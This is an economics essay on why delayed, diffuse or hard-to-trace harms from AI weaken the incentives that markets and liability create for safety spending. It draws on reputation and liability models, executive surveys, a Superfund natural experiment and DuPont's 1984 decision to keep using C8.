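# How the Delay Between AI Deployment and Harm Weakens Commercial Incentives for Safety

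## How harm can lag behind deployment, and how markets reward safety

A company that sells an unsafe product can expect losses such as fewer customers, a damaged reputation, lawsuits, higher insurance premiums or a lower share price. Economists treat the prospect of such losses as a commercial incentive for safety, since a company that foresees them has a reason to spend money on prevention. The incentive is easiest to see when harm comes quickly. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems may also cause harm that takes years to appear or that builds up in tiny amounts across millions of users, and some researchers worry about unprecedented AI catastrophes. Economists and lawyers disagree about how far the incentive applies in those cases.

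The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that private companies have fewer incentives to invest in safety when harms are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace back to their source". The report reviews the science, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. It cites a textbook on environmental policy by Baumol and Oates, a review of the economics of tobacco regulation by DeCicca, Kenkel and Lovenheim, and a paper by Dallas on short-termism and the financial crisis. Pollution, cigarettes and banking are sensible places to look for slow harm, but none of these works measures what AI companies spend on safety, so the claim is an inference from other industries. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking.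 It also noted that a company that releases risky models could lose its users' trust, which over the long run might push it towards safety more strongly than short-term competition suggests.

### How a company pays for an unsafe product

Lost sales are the most visible way markets encourage safety. In 1982 seven people died after swallowing contaminated capsules of Tylenol, an American painkiller, and the brand's market share fell from 35% to 5%. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) describes this case and others. The juice maker Odwalla's sales dropped by 90% in 1996 after bacteria in its drinks killed one person and made sixty ill. Audi's car sales fell by 69% after reports that its vehicles accelerated on their own, although a US study later attributed this to driver error. Buyers evidently respond to the risk they perceive, even when it differs from the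 real one. They can also reward safety by paying for it. If buyers understand that a $25 guard on a chainsaw will save them $100 in accident losses, they will pay for the guard, and the manufacturer will fit it.

In all three cases, the harm or supposed harm came while people were using the product or soon afterwards, and the press could name the brand. Polinsky and Shavell expect a much weaker response when losses are small, rare, hard to trace, concealed, or delayed until many years after use. The company may then lose few sales or none.

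A firm's reputational rent is the extra profit it earns across its products because buyers trust it, and loses if they stop. Large firms with several product lines have more of this rent at stake, and Polinsky and Shavell add that such firms tend to have long time horizons. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue similarly in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that a company expecting to deal with the same customers and regulators for a long time should count the value of safety as its own. But customers withdraw their trust only after they connect the harm to the firm.

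Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, depends on more conditions. The victim has to discover the injury, identify the right defendant, prove the cause, sue before the legal deadline and win while the defendant can still pay.

Insurance premiums and share prices are the two channels through which a distant cost could affect a manager early, because both can change before anyone is hurt. An insurer charges today for claims it expects later, and it can charge a careful company less if it can observe the company's precautions. Investors value a company by its expected profits, so a lawsuit they foresee in fifteen years should lower the share price now. Both channels still depend on the others, though. An insurer has nothing to price if no court would hold its client liable. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a legal study of insurance as a regulator of the most advanced AI,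 gives an example: under present law, developers would probably escape liability for various harms that arise when many AI agents interact, because nobody could establish causation.

So every channel works only if someone notices the harm, traces it to the company and makes the company pay while it still exists, or if an insurer or investor predicts that this will happen. The cost will influence the managers who decide on a release only if it arrives, or looks likely, while they are still in their jobs.

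Polinsky and Shavell expect market pressure for safety to be strongest for widely sold products, since the press and regulators watch those closely. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, so on that reasoning the makers of popular chatbots should feel strong pressure to be safe. But Askell and colleagues point out that customers cannot inspect a complex machine-learning model themselves, any more than airline passengers can inspect aviation software. It is therefore not obvious in advance how strong the pressure on AI developers will be, and much depends on whether the press, or anyone else, would see the harm.

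### Three lags between a product and its cost

"Delay" covers three separate waits.

The manifestation lag is the time from a product's release or use to the injury. Someone who plays loud music through headphones at twenty may not notice the hearing damage until fifty. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) uses a similar term, "manifestation latency", and allows for delays that span generations.

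The attribution lag is the time between an injury and accepted proof that the product caused it. Shavell's *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability* describes a person whose lung cancer may have come from a chemical plant's discharge, medical X-rays or other risks of ordinary life. Researchers may take years to find the cause, and they may never establish it for an individual patient.

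The payment lag is the time between the proof being accepted and the firm bearing the cost. A homeowner may have a surveyor's report showing that the builder laid the foundations badly, and still wait through negotiation, trial and appeal before the builder pays.

These delays add up. Better records speed up attribution and faster courts speed up payment, but neither makes a slow injury appear sooner. Delay also weakens claims, because witnesses forget and companies dissolve. Some legal systems set a long-stop period, a deadline counted from the product's sale, after which no victim can sue even if the injury was not yet known. Claims that survive can reach a company many years after the conduct that caused them, as happened to asbestos makers. Insurers and lawyers call this long-tail liability.

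Firms give less weight to a bill that is due later, even if it is certain to arrive. They compare sums due at different dates by their present value, which is what a future sum is worth today after it is reduced by a yearly percentage called the discount rate. At a discount rate of 10%, $110 due next year is worth $100 now, and $100 million in damages due in twenty years is worth about $15 million now. A firm that calculates this way will not spend $20 million today to avoid those damages. The arithmetic is sound, since $15 million invested at 10% would grow to cover them. But the firm need not set the $15 million aside, and it may have spent the money long before the victims come to court.

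### Four classes of harm

How much a delay weakens safety incentives depends on the kind of harm. A fast-feedback fault is a failure that users or buyers notice within days or months and can trace to the product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot offers unqualified legal advice when a customer asks about cancelling a booking. The agency's reputation suffers, so it has a reason to train the chatbot better or pay the model's provider to do so. Tsoy's mathematical model deducts the cost of such accidents from the agency's sales profit without any lag. Competition then generally leads agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. Even without a lag, the provider may spend too little, because it does not suffer the accidents directly and its access fees return only part of what its safety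 work is worth to all the agencies. The analysis covers only lower-impact errors and expressly excludes catastrophic risks.

Delayed harm to individuals is injury or loss that appears, or that people can recognise, only long after the release of the product that caused it. For example, a socially isolated person who talks to a chatbot every day may come to depend on it at the expense of relationships with other people. According to *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), a user reading one exchange at a time has little chance of detecting this drift over months, but the developer can see it in data pooled from many users. *Affective AI Safety* (2026), a paper on emotional harms from chatbots, adds that the timescale of a harm affects whether the person can perceive it at all. Users who feel nothing wrong do not leave, complain or sue, and may well keep paying. The developer is best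 placed to connect the harm to its product sooner, but has a commercial reason not to, because what it finds could become evidence against it. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* therefore proposes a legal duty for developers to monitor for such patterns, under which failing to know about them would itself be a breach.

Cumulative harm consists of many small effects, none of which is serious or provable alone. One possible example is epistemic erosion, in which people gradually become less able or less inclined to form well-founded beliefs for themselves. If millions of people each checked a chatbot's answers a little less carefully every year, no single user would suffer a loss that a court could value. It would also be hard to divide the blame among several AI companies, social media and schools. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), a study of liability for AI, lists the erosion of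 shared knowledge among several long-term risks where diffuse, delayed damage and short-term economic and political interests undermine investment in prevention.

It is far from certain that AI is causing this kind of cumulative harm. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that a focus on vivid catastrophes and identifiable incidents leads people to overlook damage from everyday use, but it offers its comparison with social media as a list of mechanisms to investigate and does not assume that repeated use is harmful. Bengio and colleagues call the possible society-wide effects of weakened human autonomy highly speculative and say that researchers lack methods to detect them. A company that spends nothing on the problem may or may not be ignoring real harm. Until someone can measure the effect, customers, courts and insurers have nothing definite to act on.

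Catastrophes that have never happened, such as an epidemic that someone engineers with the help of an AI system, differ from the other classes of harm because waiting produces no evidence about them until they occur. The delay need not be long, since an epidemic could follow a model's release by a few weeks. With the other harms, waiting can eventually produce evidence, first from angry customers, then from patients, then perhaps from population statistics. Askell and colleagues write that consumers can learn how safe a product is either from accurate information before release or by observing the harm it does afterwards. For an unprecedented catastrophe, consumers can't observe the harm until it is too late. The information available before release is also weak because, as Bengio and colleagues report, current tests do not reliably identify dangerous capabilities.

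Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that a technology is safe. If a technology has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, it still has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one, so a customer, insurer or investor who has seen ten such years can barely distinguish it from a technology with no risk. The record is even less informative for AI, because companies keep replacing their models with more capable ones, and an old model's good behaviour is limited evidence about a new one. Near misses, events that could have caused great harm but caused little or none, can provide some of the missing evidence if someone notices and reports them.

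### Outsiders, and bills too large to pay

Two other weaknesses in commercial incentives often accompany delay, but can also occur without it. One is that the harm may fall on people who are not the company's customers. An oil spill harms fishermen immediately, but as Polinsky and Shavell observe, the market does not penalise the oil company, because the fishermen were never buying from it. Similarly, when somebody uses an AI image generator to make sexual pictures of a person without consent, the victim may discover the harm within hours but, not being a customer, cannot respond by ceasing to buy. Liability can still penalise companies in such cases.

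The other weakness arises when the damage exceeds what the company owns. Lawyers call a firm in this position judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the full damages it might owe and so the unpayable part does not deter it. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put this into a formula. A firm under liability chooses its spending on care, *x*, to make the following total as small as possible:

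*x* + *p(x)* × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

Here *p(x)* is the probability of an accident, which falls as the firm spends more on care; *q* is the probability that the victims sue; *h* is the harm; and *y* is the firm's assets. The term min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the two, since victims can't collect more than the firm has. If the victims are sure to sue and the firm can pay in full, it takes the right amount of care. Otherwise it takes too little. A companion article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984), also treats inability to pay and escape from suit as separate problems.

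The formula does not include timing, so delay is a further weakness. Suppose an accident does $100 million of harm, the firm responsible has assets of $20 million, and there is an even chance that the victims sue. Once the accident happens, the firm can expect to pay $10 million, half of its assets. If payment would come twenty years later, its expected present value at a discount rate of 10% is about $1.5 million. Delay is also likely to reduce *q*, because harm becomes harder to prove over the years, and *y*, because the company may have declined or closed in the meantime.

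## Economic models of firms whose harms surface late

Economists have mostly studied delayed harm through separate models of reputation, liability and managers' incentives. They wrote most of these models with ordinary product quality, oil spills or industrial disease in mind. Delay enters each model differently, but discounting matters in nearly all of them, and its effect over twenty years is larger than many people would guess.

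### What a distant bill is worth today

Suppose a company will have to pay $1 billion in damages twenty years from now, and it discounts future sums at 15% a year. The present value of that payment is about $61 million. If there is also a 5% chance each year that the company closes or otherwise escapes the claim, for instance because a legal deadline passes, the chance that it is still liable after twenty years is about 36%, and the expected present value falls to about $22 million. If the victims can prove their case only half the time, it falls to about $11 million. A company that reasoned this way would turn down a $12 million precaution that was certain to prevent the whole $1 billion loss.

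If the same payment were due in three months, its present value would be about $966 million. With the same yearly chance of escape and 50% chance of proof, the company would expect to lose about $477 million, more than forty times as much as in the twenty-year case. Recent harm is probably easier to prove, so the real gap would be wider.

The 5% chance of escape and the 15% discount rate compound in the same way, and together they equal a discount rate of about 21%. Neither depends on whether the company is rich enough to pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, observe that legal scholars had used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment proof injurer" as synonyms, and propose separating them. The distinction matters for remedies because a court can, in principle, make up for the defendants who disappear by charging more to the ones it catches. But for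 the twenty-year bill in this example to have an expected present value of $1 billion, the award would have to be about $91 billion, which very few companies could pay.

The result depends heavily on the discount rate. At 5%, if the firm is certain to pay, the bill due in twenty years is worth about $377 million today, which would justify considerable spending on prevention. Finding out which rates companies actually use requires surveys and market data.

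### How much reputation a firm must have to lose

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a company would keep a promise of high quality if no court could enforce it. In their model, managers care only about money, and buyers cannot judge quality before purchase but talk freely to one another. A company that cheats one buyer therefore loses all of them by the time they next need to buy the product.

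Even with buyers this well informed, a company in a perfectly competitive market always cheats. Competition has pushed the price down to cost, so an honest company earns no extra profit on future sales and loses nothing if they stop. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for quality, so nobody supplies it. Klein and Leffler's solution is a price above the costs that a company could recover by leaving the market. A company that cheats then risks losing the extra profit. At 5% interest per period, cheating is profitable only if it brings in more than 21 times the extra profit of one honest period.

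That generous margin depends on buyers learning quickly. In a footnote, Klein and Leffler accept that if buyers communicate imperfectly or forget, or if uninformed buyers keep entering the market, cheating becomes more profitable and the price premium has to rise. They also assume that buyers know which company made the product. Where buyers can't tell, every company in the industry loses trust, so each bears only part of the loss from its own bad work.

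In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, Shapiro (1983) calculated how large the premium for high quality must be when sellers can profit by cutting quality before buyers notice. In the simplest case, buyers notice after one period, and the premium must equal the interest rate times the saving from low quality. The working-paper version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), also covers the case where several periods pass before anyone observes the quality. A short derivation gives the same condition as the working paper.

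Let a firm save an amount *c* each year by dropping some safety work. Customers find out after *L* years. Until then the firm keeps both the saving and its reputational rent, *π* a year. Once customers know, they stop paying for safety that they are not getting, so the firm loses the rent for good and no longer profits from the saving. With a discount rate of *r*, the saving over *L* years has a present value of

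*c* × (1 − 1/(1 + *r*)^*L*) / *r*

The lost rent starts only after year *L* but then continues for ever, so its present value is

*π* / (*r* × (1 + *r*)^*L*)

The firm keeps its safety standard only if it would lose at least as much as it would gain. Multiplying both amounts by *r* × (1 + *r*)^*L* gives the condition

*π* ≥ *c* × ((1 + *r*)^*L* − 1)

If a firm could save $10 million a year, with a ten-year lag and a discount rate of 15%, the saving is worth about $50 million today. Each dollar of yearly rent the firm would lose after the tenth year is worth about $1.65 today, so honesty is more profitable only if the rent exceeds about $30 million a year. The table gives this minimum rent as a multiple of the yearly saving.

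| Time until customers find out | Discount rate 5% | Discount rate 10% | Discount rate 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Ten years | 0.63 | 1.59 | 3.05 |
| Twenty years | 1.65 | 5.73 | 15.4 |

At a 15% discount rate, almost any reputation is enough to protect customers from a fault they will notice within three months. If the fault takes twenty years to surface, the firm must earn about fifteen times as much from trust each year as it would save by cutting the safety work. Some firms might meet that test for a cheap precaution, but not for an expensive one.

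The condition assumes that the saving and the rent stay constant, that all customers learn of the harm on the same date, that the firm knows this date, that customers never forgive the firm, and that nobody sues. Relaxing some of these assumptions makes the market incentive for safety look weaker. If half the customers stay after the discovery, the firm needs twice the rent. If the firm has a 5% chance each year of closing for an unrelated reason, the multiple for a twenty-year delay at a 15% discount rate rises from about 15 to about 45, because the firm may close before customers discover the harm.

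Growth, by contrast, lowers the rent needed to keep a firm honest. If the rent and the saving from cheating both grow by 10% a year indefinitely, the same multiple falls from about 15 to about 1.4. A fast-growing company therefore has much more reason to protect its reputation than the table suggests, as long as its owners expect the growth to last for decades. In Shapiro's model, a legal minimum standard also lowers the required rent, because it limits how far a firm can cut quality and so how much it can save by cheating.

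Customers may also never find out a product's true quality. Shapiro considers features that are difficult to detect even after purchase, and gives safety features as an example. If *γ* is the chance that the true quality stays hidden in a given year, the required rent becomes *c* × *r*/(1 − *γ*). At a 15% discount rate, the required rent is 1.5 times the saving if the chance of staying hidden each year is 90%, and 15 times if it is 99%. As the chance approaches 100%, the required rent grows without limit.

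In the 99% case, discovery takes a hundred years on average, yet the required rent is about the same as for a fixed lag of twenty years, because the firm cannot rule out exposure next year. Random audits or an active press could therefore keep some pressure on a company even when most of its harms take a very long time to surface.

Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, called qualities that buyers cannot judge even after normal use "credence" qualities. A patient whose surgeon has removed an appendix usually can't tell whether the operation was necessary. Rogerson (1980), in *Reputation and product quality*, likewise allows for buyers who misjudge a product after consuming it. Users can easily check some properties of a chatbot, such as whether it booked the right flight. But its effect on a user's judgement over several years might well be a credence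 quality, in which case customers would need an outside researcher or regulator to tell them about it before reputation could have any effect.

### Firms that cannot pay, or arrange not to

A firm can be held liable for harm that its customers have not noticed, but it can pay only if it has assets when the claim arrives. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that firms unable to pay in full for the harm they cause take too little care and engage in risky activities too often. They also have too little reason to buy liability insurance, since it would cover losses that they could otherwise leave to their victims.

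Beard argued in 1990 that a firm near insolvency may still take as much care as society would want, or even more. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an accident that would bankrupt the firm. Any spare dollar the firm keeps then has a 10% chance of going to its creditors, so spending that dollar on safety costs the owners only 90 cents on average. The firm gains less from safety than society does, because it will not pay the full damages, but safety is also cheaper for it. Shavell's analysis does not include this discount because it treats the cost of care as non-monetary, like a driver's attention to the road (MacMinn 2002, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*).

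van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, reject Beard's conclusion, at least for firms that raise all their money from shareholders. They argue that sensible owners would not leave a spare dollar in a firm that might go bankrupt. They would pay it to themselves as a dividend. A dollar of safety spending then costs them a full dollar of dividends, and Shavell's result returns. Mason and Swanson (1996), in *Long-term Liability and the Choice of Liquidation*, are less sure and call the effect on care an empirical question. The dividend argument seems particularly strong for slow harms, since twenty years between a product's release and the first claim give owners twenty years in which to withdraw the profits.

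Owners can also limit their liability by choosing which company carries out a dangerous activity. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) examines work that exposes people to substances that cause disease long afterwards. The eventual damages are large, so a company has a strong reason to avoid paying them, and the delay gives it plenty of time to arrange this. One method is to hand the hazardous stage of production to a separate small company. If workers fall ill decades later, they can sue the small company for the little it owns, but they cannot reach the assets of the large company that buys its output.

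To test this, Ringleb and Wiggins ran a regression on the entry of small firms into the US economy between 1967 and 1980, when liability rules were changing. They link the rule changes to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors, and conclude that companies may be shedding hazardous work on a significant scale. The evidence is indirect. The number of new firms does not show why they were founded, and large companies also contract work out to save on wages or gain flexibility. It also does not show whether the small firms took less care. The study is still one of the few attempts to look for this behaviour in data on long-latency hazards.

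Oil shipping offers more direct evidence that companies reorganize to limit liability, although the harm from a spill is immediate. When the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 effectively removed the dollar limits on damages for spills, Royal Dutch/Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced that they would cut back shipments to the US in vessels they owned or managed. One Texan trader offered to take over ownership of refiners' oil while it was at sea, along with the liability risk, for at least 10 cents a barrel. Van ’t Veld and colleagues, who describe these responses, also report that single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the US in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. The Act can't account for the whole rise, because most of those years came before it.

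A more drastic course is to close the company before the harm appears. Mason and Swanson model owners who invest in a firm, run it for one period, and then either carry on or sell its equipment and take the cash. A large claim may arrive in the second period, but if the owners have dissolved the firm by then, there is nobody to claim against. Only harm that has already occurred gives anyone a claim on a company's assets, so limited liability usually lets owners keep money they withdraw beforehand. Closing is more profitable when one period's output plus the resale value of the equipment exceeds what the firm would earn by staying open.

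*Long Tail Risks and Endogenous Liabilities* (Swanson and Mason, 1998) treats toxic waste disposal in the US before the 1980s as the clearest example. Many operators owned little beyond a lease on the land where they buried the waste. Chemicals took years to leak into groundwater, and by then the operating company had often been dissolved. The paper cites an estimate of 10,000 abandoned sites and puts the cost of cleaning them up at over $100 billion.

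Few large companies resemble a waste dump on leased land. Mason and Swanson quote the legal scholar Roe, who thought early liquidation was plausible but probably uncommon, given how managers run modern corporations. Swanson and Mason expect companies with valuable trade names to stay in business, because a trade name is worth little to anyone who buys it for another purpose. In this respect reputation supports liability, since a firm with a large reputational rent is more likely to still exist when victims sue. The earlier article lists equipment that is hard to resell among the conditions that encourage owners to liquidate, but the later one treats it as a reason to stay in business.

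### Managers who look at this year's share price

The models so far treat a firm as if its owners made every decision, but managers may have shorter horizons than owners. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) showed that managers can sacrifice the future for the present even when investors are fully rational and see through what they are doing.

His argument assumes that managers care about the current share price as well as the company's long-run value, perhaps because of their pay or the threat of a takeover. It also assumes that investors can see reported profits but not everything managers did to produce them. Suppose a manager can raise this year's profit by $10 million by cancelling safety research, but this will later cost the company the equivalent of $15 million today. Investors know that all managers face this temptation, so they value the shares as if about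 $10 million of any reported profit came from such cuts. If a manager keeps the research going, the company reports $10 million less, but investors still make the same deduction. They therefore underestimate the business, and the share price falls. As a result, every manager makes the cut, investors correctly allow for it, and shareholders are $5 million worse off at each company.

The $15 million is already a present value, so discounting does not explain that loss. This kind of short-sightedness would persist even if share prices correctly reflected an industry's average future liabilities, because investors still could not tell which company had cut its safety work. It would weaken if investors could observe safety spending, or if managers had to hold their shares for many years. Stein's model concerns profits in general, and applying it to safety research assumes that such research is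 hard for investors to see and slow to pay off.

### Safety spending in AI supply chains

Tsoy's model looks at AI companies specifically. A provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as the travel agencies with booking chatbots. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each firm over the access fee, the firms add safety training of their own, and finally they compete for customers. Each firm's cost per unit of output is

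*a* + *b* / *N*^*β*

Here *N* is the combined effective amount of safety training data from the provider and the firm, and *β* measures how quickly more data reduces accidents. The term *b* is the extra cost from accidents that more training would prevent, and *a* covers everything else.

A firm that makes its chatbot safer lowers its own costs and can take sales from its rivals. It counts those sales as a gain, but for the industry they are partly a transfer between firms, so firms spend more on safety than is best for the industry. Tsoy also finds that, when competition is strong enough, firms spend more than is best under a measure of welfare that includes consumers' gains from the product. But this measure leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, so the finding does not mean that firms make their products safer than society would want. However, as more firms enter the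 market, each earns less and prefers a lower level of safety.

The provider's position is different because its training benefits every firm at once. With enough firms, the provider may do so much training that the firms add none of their own. It may still spend less on training than the firms would collectively pay for, since its fees return only part of the benefit. Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider does not help, because the provider raises its fees to cover it. New liability usually increases safety spending if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, new liability mainly reduces everyone's profits, and safety spending may fall.

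None of these accident costs arrives late. Tsoy does not estimate the effect of delay, but the model allows a rough estimate. When the firms do their own training, the total amount of data they choose is proportional to *b* raised to the power 1/(1 + *β*). If the accident costs came twenty years later and the firms discounted them at 15%, *b* would shrink to about 6% of its original value. With *β* equal to 1, the firms would then choose about a quarter as much safety data as before. The amount of data falls less than the penalty does because the first units of training prevent the most accidents and remain worthwhile.

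The same method would not work for catastrophes, which Tsoy excludes. The formula relies on neural scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors decline as its training data grows. Researchers can measure these patterns only for errors that occur often enough to count. Tsoy's approximations also require the preventable accident costs to be small compared with the firms' profit margins, and an accident large enough to bankrupt a firm would violate that assumption. Other economists have modelled how fast society should adopt a technology whose damage is still unknown, but that is a different question from how much a company will spend to prevent the damage.

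## Surveys and natural experiments on how firms treat distant costs

Researchers can check Stein's account of short-sighted managers by asking managers how they decide. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20 more at length. Of those surveyed, 78% said they would give up economic value to keep reported earnings smooth, and 55% said they would avoid starting a project they expected to be very profitable if it meant missing analysts' earnings forecast for the quarter. The executives feared that the share price would fall sharply if they missed the forecast.

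*Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, reports that executives surveyed in late 2003 said they met targets by changing what the business did, not by adjusting the accounts. That may partly reflect the date, since the Enron scandal had recently made creative accounting dangerous. Such operational changes matter for safety because, unlike accounting tricks, they could include cuts to testing or maintenance.

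Executives have little reason to invent an admission like this, so it is probably more reliable than a claim to be far-sighted. But the percentages do not show how much value they would sacrifice, because an executive who would postpone an advertising campaign by a month counts the same as one who would cancel a research programme. The answers also describe what executives say they would do, which may differ from what they have done. And the survey covered earnings and disclosure, so applying it to safety spending requires a further inference.

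### The discount rates companies state to investors

*Corporate Discount Rates* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) collects the discount rates that companies actually use. Most listed companies hold a conference call with analysts every quarter, and managers sometimes mention the return they require from new investments. Gormsen and Huber, with a team of assistants, read all 74,000 paragraphs that contained a relevant term in calls from 2002 to 2021. The resulting dataset covers about 2,500 large firms in 20 countries.

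Firms' stated discount rates are often well above their own estimates of their cost of capital, the return their lenders and shareholders demand. Part of the gap arises because many firms leave head-office costs out of a project's forecast and raise the discount rate to compensate. Among firms that include these costs, the gap is much smaller but does not disappear.

Firms are also slow to change their discount rates. When the perceived cost of capital changes, discount rates show no related change for about two years. After three or four years they have moved by about a quarter as much, and they take more than ten years to catch up. The cost of capital fell after 2010, and because discount rates did not fully follow, the average gap between the two in the US grew by about 2.5 percentage points between 2002 and 2021. Raising a discount rate by that much, from 10% to 12.5%, reduces the present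 value of a $1 billion payment due in twenty years from about $149 million to about $95 million.

Managers have more reason to be accurate in these statements than in survey answers, because analysts can compare the statements with later results and lawyers can use them as evidence if investors sue. Firms with a larger gap also invest less in the following year, which suggests that the stated rates guide decisions. However, only about 3% of calls enter the dataset, and managers may want to sound strict in front of investors. Many argue on the calls that a stable, high rate stops executives from spending on empire-building.

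These calls did not cover how to value lawsuits decades away, but most firms use one discount rate for all their investment calculations. A manager who proposes a safety measure as an investment, with avoided damages as its return, would therefore probably face the same rate as one who proposes a new factory.

### Pollution after changes in liability law

Changes in the law offer evidence that does not depend on what managers say. When a new rule affects some firms but not similar ones, it creates what economists call a natural experiment, and researchers can compare the two groups before and after the change.

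The US Supreme Court created a natural experiment in 1998 with its ruling in *United States v. Bestfoods*, a case about the federal Superfund law, which makes polluters pay to clean up contaminated land. FindLaw's *Supreme Court Issues Major Decision Limiting Liability of Corporate Parents Under CERCLA* explains that, under the ruling, a parent company does not owe a subsidiary's clean-up costs merely because it takes an active part in running the subsidiary. It is liable only if it managed or directed the polluting operations, or if a court finds grounds to ignore the legal separation between the two companies. Lower courts had previously disagreed about this, so the ruling gave parents new protection in some parts of the country and changed little in others.

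Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared regions where parent companies gained protection from liability with regions where little changed. They found that subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5–9% where parents gained protection. The plants spent less on preventing pollution and apparently did not produce more. Sussman (2019), in his *Discussion* of the paper, puts the fall in production-related prevention at 15–17%. Akey and Appel trace the increase in emissions to the less solvent subsidiaries, whose bills the parent might otherwise have had to pay, as the judgment-proof theory predicts.

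Clean-up bills tend to arrive long after the pollution, yet companies changed their behaviour when a court ruling changed who would pay them. A 2018 draft by Akey and Appel estimated that emissions rose by 10%. It also found that shares in the most exposed parent companies gained over 1% more than expected, so investors apparently noticed too. This is evidence that distant liability has some effect, but it can't show how much delay weakens that effect, because the ruling changed who paid but not when.

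Many US states passed their own versions of the Superfund law, and some imposed strict liability, under which a polluter must pay even if it was not careless. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares accidental toxic releases across states and over time, and finds that strict liability made them less frequent and less severe.

That result appears only when the statistical model allows pollution to influence the law as well as the reverse. This correction is reasonable, because states with many bad spills may be more likely to adopt strict laws, which could make the laws look ineffective in a simple comparison. The effect also varied with firm size. Small firms, which are harder to hold liable, may have specialised in riskier production. However, their number did not necessarily grow in response, which is somewhat hard to reconcile with Ringleb and Wiggins's evidence that hazardous work moved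 to new small companies.

### DuPont's decision in 1984

Comparisons of many firms do not reveal what any manager knew or expected. Lawsuits against the American chemical company DuPont made thousands of internal documents public, and *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses them to reconstruct a single decision.

DuPont used the chemical PFOA, or C8, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. By 1984 people inside the company knew that C8 was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. That year employees quietly collected tap water from nearby homes and public fountains, and tests found C8 in the samples. In May the heads of the business units met to decide whether to stop using C8, keep using it but install an incinerator to reduce emissions, or carry on as before. They chose to carry on, and the company more than doubled production.

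Giving up C8 would have put $100–200 million of yearly profit at risk. The incinerator was far cheaper, at $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales estimate the present value of its cost in 1984 at $18.8 million. They estimate the harm to health at $369 million, so the incinerator was worth buying for society as a whole. The health estimate counts only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the six nearest water districts and excludes environmental damage.

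Shareholders were concerned with how much DuPont would have to pay. Shapira and Zingales assume that the executives foresaw the later penalties exactly. They discount each payment at 9.8%, the interest rate on short-term US government debt at the time, which gives the following values.

| Year | Payment | Amount | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | State fine | $0.2 million | under $0.1 million |
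| 2005 | Settlement over drinking water | $107 million | $15 million |
| 2005 | Health study and medical monitoring | about $350 million | $49 million |
| 2005 | Settlement with the federal environmental regulator | $16.5 million | $2 million |
| 2017 | Settlement of about 3,500 personal lawsuits | $670 million | $31 million |

The payments add up to more than $1.1 billion but were worth a little under $100 million in 1984. Spending $18.8 million to avoid a loss of $100 million is worthwhile only if the chance of having to pay is above about 19%. If the executives thought the chance was lower, polluting was the better choice for shareholders. Most of the $100 million comes from the payments in 2005. If DuPont had instead made a single payment of $1 billion in 2017, it would have been worth only about $46 million in 1984, raising the threshold to about 41%.

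Shapira and Zingales cannot know whether the executives put the chance of having to pay below 19%, but argue that they probably did, because DuPont paid only after four unlikely events. The victims found a lawyer, Robert Bilott, who normally defended chemical companies and knew where to look. DuPont's lawyers wrote frank emails before they understood that a court could obtain them. West Virginia had just begun to let people claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Bilott's team spent settlement money on a health study of about 65,000 people, which established the link to disease. If the four events were independent and each had a 50% chance, the chance of all four was about 6%.

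This argument is weak because almost any detailed history seems improbable in retrospect. DuPont's executives had to worry about every route to a large penalty, including other lawyers, regulators and whistleblowers, not just the one that occurred. An amnesty in 1991 provides more convincing evidence. When the federal regulator offered chemical companies partial amnesty for risks they had failed to report, they sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. A company in 1984 could therefore reasonably have expected to keep such a secret for a long time.

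There is also some doubt about what the executives believed. The memo of the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that C8 was not a health hazard at low levels of long-term exposure. Shapira and Zingales reply that the memo left out important findings, and that company insiders called C8 their "number one legal issue". They accept that the documents contain no clear evidence of a conscious decision to harm people. Their calculation therefore shows that polluting could have been profitable, but not that anyone at DuPont made the same calculation.

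The threshold also depends on the choice of discount rate. Shapira and Zingales discount DuPont's profits from C8 at 17.1%, because profits are risky, but use the lower rate for penalties. If DuPont had used 17.1% for everything, the penalties would have been worth about $21 million and the incinerator would have cost about $9 million, putting the threshold a little over 40%. Damage to DuPont's reputation, which the calculation sets at zero, would lower it.

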